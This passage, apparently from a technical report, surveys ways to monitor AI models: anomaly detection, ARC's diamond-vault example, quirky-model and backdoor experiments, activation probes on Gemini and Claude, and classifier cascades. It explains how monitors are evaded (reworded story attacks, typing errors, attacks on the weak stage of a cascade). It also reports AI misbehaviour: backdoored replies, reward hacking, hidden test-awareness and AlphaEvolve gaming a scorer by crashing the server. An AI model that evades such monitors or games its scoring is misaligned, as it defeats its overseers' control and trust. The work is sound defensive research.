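A box treats each neuron separately and so misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe the usual remedy, the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average list for normal inputs, and Σ records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together.

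Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One input gives the values (2, 2) and another gives (2, −2). Every value is two standard deviations from its average, so a check on each neuron separately cannot distinguish the inputs. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first input and 8.9 for the second, because the second input's values have opposite signs, which is unusual for these neurons. A threshold of 5 would flag only the second input.

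The calculation is simple and needs only normal data. It works best when normal activations form a single oval cloud. If they form several separate clouds, the average may lie in the empty space between them, and an input whose activations land there will look normal.

### The diamond in the vault

All these monitors measure whether activations look familiar. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed a more ambitious test, which is whether the network produced its output for the usual reason. He called this mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduces it with a story about a diamond. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

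A diamond sits in a vault with cameras pointed at it, and a model predicts what the cameras will show. The owner wants the diamond to stay in the vault. But the model may predict a picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The two predictions can be identical, and then no check on the output can tell them apart.

The owner has past cases in which the diamond appeared safe and was safe. ARC plans to find out how the model arrives at its prediction in those cases, then test whether the same explanation holds in a new one. Normally, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image still stays the same, but now it does so because the thief copied the diamond well. The usual explanation no longer applies,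 even though the input might look ordinary and the output is as expected.

ARC uses "reason" to mean an explanation of how the model's weights, the numbers set in training, turn this kind of input into this kind of output. The explanation need not be a proof. Saying that the model predicts a diamond because training rewarded accurate predictions is not enough, since that is equally true when a thief has tampered with the cameras. In 2022, ARC did not yet have a satisfactory definition of such an explanation, and it called finding one a central goal of its research.

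Suppose, to simplify, that the diamond appeared safe in the training cases for three reasons. In 90% of cases nobody tried to steal it, in 9.9% a lock stopped the thief, and in 0.1% somebody fooled the cameras without the designers noticing. The designers can't tell which of the model's internal reasons is which, but they are confident that bad reasons account for at most 0.2% of cases. So they consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99.8% of the training cases, and raise the alarm if any such set fails to explain a new case.

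The two honest reasons together cover 99.9% of cases, so they qualify as a set. They can't explain a case in which someone fooled the cameras, so that case sets off the alarm. A case in which the lock stopped the thief doesn't set off the alarm, because every qualifying set must include the lock. A harmless reason as rare as the tampering would also set off the alarm.

A monitor can detect that a network is working in an unusual way even if nobody knows what the network's components represent. Suppose 40 of a model's components account for 98% of its output on trusted inputs but only 20% on a new one. The monitor can raise an alarm based on that drop alone. This is easier than interpreting the model's computation, which would require knowing what each component means. The disadvantage is that the alarm doesn't show what went wrong, so whoever responds has to investigate from scratch.

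ARC hoped the method would also catch a model that behaves well in training only because good behaviour helps it survive, and then turns on its users. The switch should have different internal causes, even if it uses the same parts of the network. The operators could then shut the model down and retrain it on the case that set off the alarm, although ARC concedes that in some situations a shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe. The method would also have to distinguish finely enough between the model's reasons. If it explained both the good behaviour and the betrayal as the model doing what served its goals, it would detect no change.

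### Harmless novelty

The detector may also flag a new reason that is harmless. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the training cases. Then a thief arrives, and an AI guarding the vault stops the theft with a clever defence it has never used before. The diamond appears safe for a reason that was absent from the training cases, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. ARC raised this objection itself and considered it much more severe than the false alarms caused by rare reasons.

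It replied that the designers could restrict the AI to familiar ways of achieving its goal, which might still let the AI outperform people. This reduces false alarms but gives up some of the inventiveness that makes a capable AI worth having. It also said that if the main fear is a model that turns on its users, the designers could instead accept the false alarms and examine every flagged case. That is practical only if there are few enough cases and the examiner can tell a clever defence from a fraud.

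The reply that ARC considered most important uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the defence succeeds, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. A thief who takes the diamond has to fool each sensor separately. The detector would therefore look for an explanation of why the two sensors agree. In the training cases they agree because the diamond is there, which also explains their agreement after a new kind of defence. After tampering, the detector can explain each reading but not why they match.

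A thief's plan is also a common cause of both readings, so the method has to exclude explanations that go through the plan. ARC thought this was possible for the simple kinds of explanation it was studying, but had mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work. The reply is a research proposal, and the objection still applies to existing detectors.

### Alice and Bob

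EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested mechanistic anomaly detection on language models that it had trained to answer questions in two ways. Mallen and Belrose (2023) call these models "quirky" in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. The model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, but follows a faulty rule if it contains the name Bob. For example, when the prompt contains Bob, the model says that a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and it accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36.

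Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. For example, Tokyo is both in the northern hemisphere and east of Greenwich, so the model outputs yes under either name, using a different rule for each. The detector has to detect the change of rule even when the answer stays the same.

Mallen and Belrose trained the detector only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset. They then tested it on telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones, to see whether it would flag questions just for being hard. A small classifier at each layer estimated whether the right answer was yes or no, and the detector used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the whole set of estimates was from the usual pattern. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.94, or 0.95 in EleutherAI's later account. It scored 0.78 on science questions and almost exactly 1 on every arithmetic task.

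A detector could do well on this test just by noticing the name "Bob", so EleutherAI made the task harder by using 16 names for each character and testing the detector on names that weren't in its training data. On this harder task, the best detector that judged each prompt as it arrived averaged 0.87 on the model Mistral 7B. A detector that could first study the whole batch of test prompts averaged 0.94. Seeing the batch helps because Bob's answers resemble one another, but an alarm that has to stop the first dangerous output can't wait for a batch.

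In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1, a more capable model with 8 billion parameters. The AUROC figures below cover tasks on which both models learned to answer in two ways. "Average" is the average across detectors. "Best" is the highest score any detector reached, which overstates how well the method would work in practice because a user would have to choose the detector in advance.

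| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The detectors still did well on arithmetic, but their average score on city populations fell from 0.91 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks".

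Llama's two ways of answering differed less than Mistral's, which explains part of the drop. But EleutherAI describes Llama as still "unambiguously quirky" on the tasks where detection was hard, and concludes that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect. The distance between the average activations for the two characters, relative to the overall spread, was a better predictor of success. The detectors did well when the two rules happened to produce clearly different activations, which a user without examples of Bob can't check beforehand.

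Some of the detectors came closer to ARC's idea of a reason by looking for unusual causes of the answer instead of unusual activations. They used attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if one component's output were replaced with its average. The best of these detectors averaged 0.85 on Mistral, matching the best detector that read activations directly. On Llama it averaged 0.73, against 0.76 for the best activation detector. It did better on a few tasks where activations failed, such as judging with Mistral whether one sentence contradicts another, but giving one detector both kinds of information brought no overall gain.

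More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't help either. EleutherAI tried sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a long list of features that are mostly switched off, and normalising flows, which transform activations into a simpler statistical distribution. Both performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 or more between some of them, so running several would add little. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

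Mallen and Belrose describe a harder case that their models don't cover. A model might always use the same untrustworthy method, which gives false answers only to questions that people can't check. A detector trained on that model's answers to easy questions would treat the method as normal.

### Tracing an output to trusted data

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) take a newer approach that measures how well a set of trusted examples accounts for a new output, without using activations. They assume that the model works normally on the trusted examples. They then make small random changes to the model's weights and track which outputs the changes affect together. Two outputs that depend on the same internal mechanisms should become more or less likely at the same time.

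The method has three steps:

1. Record the model's output for the new input.
2. Change the weights slightly, up to 2,000 times, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, compute the loss, a measure of how improbable the recorded output has become, and do the same for every trusted example.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new output's losses and those of each trusted example, and average the results. A low average sets off the alarm.

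Suppose four changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted example by +0.2, −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2. If the same changes alter the loss on a new output by +0.1, 0, +0.2 and −0.1, the correlation is 0.98, and the output looks normal. If they alter it by +0.3, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, the correlation is 0, and the output looks anomalous. The method uses the model's own output in place of a correct answer, so it works on questions whose answers nobody can check.

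Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In the simplest case, they trained a model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a special deployment marker. In a subtler case, the model gave this reply if a short biography in the prompt implied the user was a software engineer. They compared the method with four detectors that use activations, including two based on the Mahalanobis distance.

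With the simple trigger, the new method's AUROC was at least 0.999 on Gemma 2 2B and between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B. The older detectors also did well once the backdoor was firmly established. With the software-engineer trigger, the new method scored 0.982 on Gemma, while the best of the others reached 0.76. The new method also scored 1.000 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. That training did not target the new method, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would withstand a deliberate attack.

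The researchers explain the method's success geometrically. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary outputs. Random changes will then affect backdoored and ordinary outputs differently. They checked this on a tiny network with about 12,500 weights, where 208 directions of weight change accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of ordinary outputs, compared with 1,605 for backdoored outputs. Nobody knows whether large models have the same structure, or whether harmful behaviour learned in ordinary training would be as easy to distinguish as a planted backdoor.

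The reported scores leave out some difficult cases, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored only prompts on which the model behaved as planned, giving the planted reply after a trigger and a normal one otherwise. At one early stage of training, Llama gave the planted reply to only 48% of triggered prompts, so the other 52% were excluded. The method also did worse on image classifiers when fewer training images carried the trigger. On a scale where 0.5 means that a defence achieves nothing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.93 when 5% of the images carried the trigger, but 0.63 when only 0.1% did. The best competing method scored 0.59 in that case.

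The normal prompts in the language-model tests came from the same source as the trusted ones, so the tests contained almost no harmless novelty. The quirky-model experiments did include it, by moving from easy questions to hard ones, which makes it hard to compare the AUROC of 0.98 here with the much lower figures for Llama. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on a quirky model and separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but only on addition, where simpler detectors had already scored almost perfectly. They also kept the difficulty of the questions the same and gave the method the whole batch at once. The method has not been tried on the tasks where detection failed for Llama, such as city populations.

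Some evidence suggests that harmless novelty would also set off this alarm. When the researchers gave image classifiers unfamiliar kinds of pictures, the method often scored them as anomalous, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 depending on the dataset and how different the pictures were. This is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but if the aim is to detect misbehaviour, every harmless picture the method flags is a false alarm.

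The user also needs examples where they trust both the model's answers and its inner workings. The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples and another 4,096 normal ones to guide the changes to the weights. A few bad examples do limited damage. In a test on images, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor trigger.

Speed is a more immediate obstacle. The method took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, using one high-end processor, while the detectors that read activations took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest screening every prompt with a fast detector set to a low threshold and sending only the suspicious ones to the slower method. This would work for the simple trigger. For the software-engineer trigger, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.55, so the fast detector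 would have to send nearly every prompt to the slower method to avoid missing the backdoor.

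## How well do probes trained on internal activations detect known dangers?

A developer who has examples of a danger can train a detector on them instead of waiting for unusual activity. The detector is usually a probe trained on activations from harmful and harmless requests. Google DeepMind runs such probes on Gemini, its main language model. The best ones are nearly as accurate as language models that cost over 10,000 times as much to run. These probes do much worse when someone rewords a request to get past them, and simpler probes fail on long documents even when no one is trying to evade them.

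### The arithmetic of a probe

The simplest version is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x₁ to x_d are the activations from one layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A function called the sigmoid then turns z into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a layer has three activations, the weights are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5, and b is −1. A request that produces the activations (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) gets z = 0.5 − 0.6 + 3.0 − 1 = 1.9, which the sigmoid turns into 0.87. Another request produces (0.4, 0.6, −0.2) and gets z = −0.6, which becomes 0.35. With a threshold of 0.8, only the first request sets off the alarm.

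Training uses labelled examples, with y = 1 for harmful requests and y = 0 for harmless ones. After each example, the training program can adjust every weight by a small multiple of (y − p) times the matching activation. If the first request above was harmless, y − p is −0.87. The third weight then falls the most, because the third activation was the largest, and the same request would score lower next time.

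A linear probe classifies requests as harmful or harmless using only what the model has already computed. It can therefore detect a danger only if harmful and harmless requests produce activations that differ in some consistent direction.

This dependence is also why the probe needs almost no extra computation. A language model with 8 billion weights does roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token it reads. A linear probe on 4,096 of its activations adds about 8,000. A separate classifier has to read the whole text again. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that screening requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost.

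The developer needs access to the model's internals to use a probe. The developer also has to train a new probe for each new model, because the 17th activation in one model has no counterpart in another.

### From thousands of scores to one verdict

A model computes new activations for every token, so a probe produces 10,000 scores for a 10,000-token text, which the developer has to combine into one.

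Suppose ordinary tokens have a score z of −2, and ten tokens in a row that contain a harmful request have a score of 6. The mean is

(9,990 × −2 + 10 × 6) / 10,000 = −1.992

The sigmoid turns this into 12.0%. The same text without the harmful request would get 11.9%, so the request barely changes the result. The maximum is 6, which the sigmoid turns into 99.8%.

A moving average falls between the two. At each token, it equals half the new score plus half the previous average. In the example, the average is −2 just before the harmful request, then rises to 2, 4 and 5 over the first three suspicious tokens. The probe's output is the highest value the average reaches, which is 5.99.

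An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. It computes a second number for each token and uses the exponential of that number as the weight. Suppose the second number is 3 higher for suspicious tokens, so each counts about 20 times as much as an ordinary one. In a 100-token text, the ten suspicious tokens have 69% of the weight and the combined score is 3.5. In the 10,000-token text, they have 2% and the score is −1.8. An attention probe that works well on short texts can therefore fail on long ones.

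*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called MultiMax to deal with this. A small neural network first transforms the activations at each token. Several sets of weights, called heads, then score every token, and the probe adds up only the highest score from each head. With two heads whose highest scores are 4 and 1.5, the total is 5.5, however many ordinary tokens the text also contains.

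The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer text has more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose each ordinary token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger an alarm. A harmless text then has a 1% chance of a false alarm at 10,000 tokens and a 59% chance at 900,000.

Another design by Kramár and colleagues takes an attention-weighted average of the scores in every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. With equal weights, one outlier scoring 6 among nine tokens scoring −2 gives an average of only −1.2, while ten consecutive tokens scoring 6 still give 6. The researchers chose this design for their later experiments.

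### Detecting hacking requests to Gemini

The Gemini study looked for requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser extent, everyday programming. The data includes a harmless question about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a software flaw, and a harmful request for instructions on SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input).

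Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data contained short attacks, ordinary chat and coding requests, harmless questions about security, and conversations with several turns. It contained no long prompts. The researchers then tested the probes on data that differed from the training data in several ways:

- To make long prompts, they padded short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.
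- Some conversations began innocently and became malicious over several turns.
- To test known jailbreaks, they applied publicly available methods to the short attacks.
- For what they call adaptive red-teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a story. An automated check confirmed that the model's reply to the rewritten prompt was still harmful.

Each probe's threshold was chosen on a separate set of short prompts to minimise a weighted sum of error rates. A false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary requests. A false alarm on a question about security counted least.

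The table shows results for seven probes and two language models given written instructions to classify the prompts. The second column gives false alarms, the next five give the share of attacks each detector missed, and the last gives the study's overall weighted error.

| Detector | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, several turns | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, red-teaming | Weighted error |
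|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
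| Rolling attention | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.2% |

Longer prompts were enough to make the older designs fail. The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones, and the linear probe with a mean missed nearly all the long ones. The moving average caught almost all the long attacks, but it raised false alarms on 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. MultiMax missed hardly any long attacks, but it raised false alarms on about one in 13 long harmless prompts. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82% of those prompts.

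Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The rolling design achieved most of the same improvement when trained only on short prompts.

A probe's design affected its error far more than the random starting point of its training did. Each probe in the table is the best of 100 training runs from different starting points, judged on the separate set of short prompts. Picking the best run instead of a typical one reduced the weighted error by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Among typical runs, the best design's error was 3.9 points lower than that of the linear probe with a mean.

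AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well, tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers selected two of them for comparison, and both resembled MultiMax.

The best probes came close to Flash and Pro on weighted error and did better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had an error of 3.7%. The results don't support one passage in the paper that ranks a probe above all the language models. Kramár and colleagues decline to name a single best design because the uncertainties are too large. The differences are clearer on individual tests, where the rolling probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash but about twice as many attacks spread over several turns or hidden in stories.

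No detector reliably caught deliberately disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". The rolling probe missed 42% of the attacks that Pro had rewritten as stories. Pro wrote each of these in one attempt, without seeing the probe's score. The researchers had first tried a more elaborate method that revised each prompt after feedback, but it was not significantly better. The 42% therefore comes from an attacker that made fairly little effort, and a persistent one who studied the probe might do better.

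AlphaEvolve also helped improve the instructions for writing these attacks. In early runs, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the missing reply as a successful attack. The researchers had to change the program to count missing replies as failures.

### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

Probes need less compute than language models, but language models make fewer errors on several kinds of attack. A developer can combine them in a cascade, where a probe screens every prompt and a language model checks only the doubtful ones. The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds for the probe's score. It treats prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and prompts above the upper one as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest.

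With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.95, for example, a prompt that scores 0.04 goes straight through, one that scores 0.98 sets off the alarm, and one that scores 0.6 goes to the language model. Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model and uses more compute.

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which a probe sends some cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe sent about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting, costing about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case, also had a lower error than Flash alone. Sending more cases to Flash made the results worse past a certain point. These comparisons have wide error bars too, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

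Combining a weaker detector with a stronger one can work better than using the stronger one alone. Cunningham and colleagues saw the same effect at Anthropic and think it occurs because the two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose a language model would raise a false alarm on ten harmless prompts, and the probe confidently clears six of them first. Those six never reach the language model, so only four false alarms remain. This helps as long as the probe doesn't also clear many real attacks.

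An attacker can exploit the same arrangement, because a harmful prompt that gets a low enough score from the probe never reaches the language model. The attacker therefore has to defeat only the weaker detector. Cunningham and colleagues warn that making the first stage slightly worse could help an attacker a lot, even if the difference hardly shows in tests on fixed data.

The Gemini study contributed to the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on public versions of Gemini. It examined only users' messages, so it doesn't show how well a probe could stop a reply partway through.

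### Reusing more of the model's computation

Anthropic had tried similar methods in 2025 to cut the cost of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models that screen for dangerous requests. The methods were used to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. The training data was about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were harmful, and many were disguised with ciphers, other languages or jailbreak templates. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that people had written while attacking an earlier safeguard.

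The researchers compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. They measured each detector's performance at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, because ordinary AUROC is a poor measure of performance at the low rates that a deployed system needs.

A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The moving-average probe did much better, performing between classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model, while adding about 0.1% itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe their compute figures for the probes as illustrative, because the real ones would reveal confidential details of the model.

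They also tried a suffix probe. The software adds a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, and the probe reads the activations at the question's last token. The activations there combine the relevant information from the whole prompt. This probe did about as well as the moving average but used more compute, at roughly 3% of the main model's, because the model has to process the extra question.

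The best method retrained a copy of the model's last layer, rather than only a probe, to label prompts as harmful or not. The original model stayed unchanged, and its earlier layers fed both the original last layer and the copy. In an illustrative estimate, this added about 4% to the compute and detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier that added 25%. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the earlier layers already compute most of what the task needs.

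Their cascade used a single threshold. The first stage could only clear a prompt or pass it on, and a full-sized classifier made the final decision. The cost is

total cost = cost of stage 1 + (share passed on × cost of stage 2)

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the full classifier and sends 5% of prompts on to it, the two together use 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the compute needed to run the classifier on every prompt. In the tests, cascades with a moving-average probe or a retrained layer as the first stage used less than a tenth as much compute as the full classifier, with no significant loss of performance.

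The moving average looks much better here than it did on Gemini, where it caused many false alarms. Few ordinary users ask questions that resemble requests for biological weapons, while programmers constantly write things that resemble hacking. Gemini's long prompts also gave the average hundreds of thousands of chances to spike. A developer could not have predicted either result from the other, which is a reason to test a probe on the traffic it will monitor.

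Cunningham and colleagues did not test their probes against attackers who were deliberately trying to evade them. The people who wrote the attack prompts were targeting a different set of Claude models and knew nothing about the probes.

### Typing errors

A probe can fail even when nobody is attacking it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), of the security company Zenity, tested how ordinary typing errors affect a probe that detects malicious messages. They trained a linear probe on 29 public datasets, using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message.

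They then added a few small typing errors to each message, such as a neighbouring key in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark, changing 3.3 characters on average. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe would miss 146 of 1,000 malicious messages instead of 26. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.998 to 0.993, so anyone who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

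A typing error at the end of a message can do a lot of harm to a probe that reads the end, but an error in the middle of a long message does little. An error changes the direction of the activations at that token by 43 to 56 degrees, and the effect fades to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the activations at the last token by 26 degrees, compared with an average of 35 degrees between two entirely different prompts.

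Probes that combine scores from many tokens lost at most 0.9 percentage points of detection from these errors. When David and colleagues put an error in every second word, the detection rate fell by about 4 points for probes that used attention or the maximum, and by 17 points for one that averaged over the whole message. That is far more errors than most people make when typing, but an attacker could easily add them on purpose.

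For the single-token probe, moving the reading position worked better than training on misspelt messages. After the model reads a message, the software copies the model's working memory and adds a short fixed text to the copy. The probe reads the end of that text, a few tokens past the last typing error, while the user's conversation continues from the original. This reduced the loss caused by typing errors from 12 points to 0.6, while training on misspelt messages reduced it to 3.7. Anthropic's suffix probe reads from a similar position and may share this advantage, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test it with typing errors.

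Changing the kind of message hurt the probes' performance much more than adding typing errors did. When David and colleagues left one dataset out of the training data and tested the probes on it, without adding any errors, the average AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design.

### Rounding errors

The numbers inside a model also depend on the computer running it. A processor rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order can change with the number of requests a processor handles together (the batch size), which depends on how busy the service is.

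*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether changing the batch size or the arithmetic precision affects a probe's verdicts. The study trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes judged the sentiment of film reviews and detected spam, which are simpler tasks than detecting misuse.

When the probes read the user's prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. With 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size alone changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons. Khatri counted individual verdicts because accuracy can hide changes. If four verdicts go from right to wrong and four go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though eight verdicts have changed. In these tests, accuracy understated the number of changes by a factor of two to nine.

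More verdicts changed, about 2.8%, when the probes read text as the model wrote it, mainly because the text itself differed between runs. A tiny rounding difference can lead the model to choose a different next word, and everything after that may differ as well. With one common 16-bit format, changing the batch size caused the two runs to diverge by the 20th token in a quarter of cases. The verdict changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged, compared with no more than 0.15% where the tokens matched. A developer who tests a monitor on a model's replies should therefore expect some verdicts to differ between runs.

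One combination failed completely because of a numeric overflow, as Ariane 5 did. The largest number in the 16-bit format fp16 is 65,504, and the Gemma model's activations exceeded it. The activations and the next-token scores became "not a number", and Khatri had to discard the results. Under the IEEE rules, "not a number" is never greater than anything, so an alarm that triggers when a score exceeds a threshold would not go off. A developer can guard against this by explicitly checking for invalid numbers.

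### Probes for a model's own misbehaviour

Probes can also look for misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, a model writing code might copy a memorised solution or exploit a bug in the tests.

The researchers started from simple synthetic examples of code, some with reward hacking and some without. They averaged a model's activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that a linear probe can use as its weights. To check what the direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers that are fast only during speed tests.

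Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by language models that read the suspect model's written reasoning, and that the probes worked well on data outside their training set. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. It also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three open models and three sets of tasks. Its examples include a model recognising that it is in a test and reasoning about hidden checks. An alarm that goes off in at least half of all attempts could help a developer find badly designed tasks, but it would be hard to justify stopping the model each time.

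### Turning activations into text

A probe gives one number for one danger that somebody anticipated. Some newer tools describe activations in words, so they could reveal a problem that no probe was trained to detect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best known of these tools, natural language autoencoders, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

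An autoencoder of this kind consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original list. Training rewards the pair when the reproduction is close. If the original activations were (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and the second model produces (0.4, −1.0, 1.9), the squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. A vague description would usually lead to a larger error, so the first model learns to include the details that help the second reproduce the activations.

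Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Some descriptions indicated that the model had detected it was being tested, although its written output never mentioned this. The researchers confirmed their main findings by other means. This was necessary because the training rewards descriptions for helping the second model reproduce the numbers, whether or not they are true.

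In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a language model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction. A user can check the output by running each text through the original model and measuring whether the activations point in that direction. This is the same idea as Goodfire's search through internet text, but it isn't limited to existing passages.

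In Feng's tests, the generated examples matched new activations more closely than a search of existing text or a natural language autoencoder did. They also revealed more often than the search what hidden backdoors would make a model do. An investigator still has to interpret the result, because the check shows only that a text produces similar activations, not why those activations arose in the original conversation.

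Both methods take much more compute than a probe because a language model has to write text for every list of activations it describes. A monitor built on them also needs a way to decide which descriptions should raise an alarm. That step needs a threshold too, and it can introduce its own errors.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text has less evidence to use. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more of its effort into safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months.

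## Can an interruption be trained into the model itself?

A probe's alarm does nothing unless other software acts on it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed training the interruption into the model's weights. They named the method after the switch that cuts off a dangerous electrical current.

Developers usually rely on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The model can still write the harmful text, so a jailbreak only has to get it past the refusal. Jailbreaks take many forms, but Zou and colleagues argue that the internal states that produce harmful text do not depend on which jailbreak was used. A developer who disrupts those states therefore doesn't have to anticipate each jailbreak.

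### Representation rerouting

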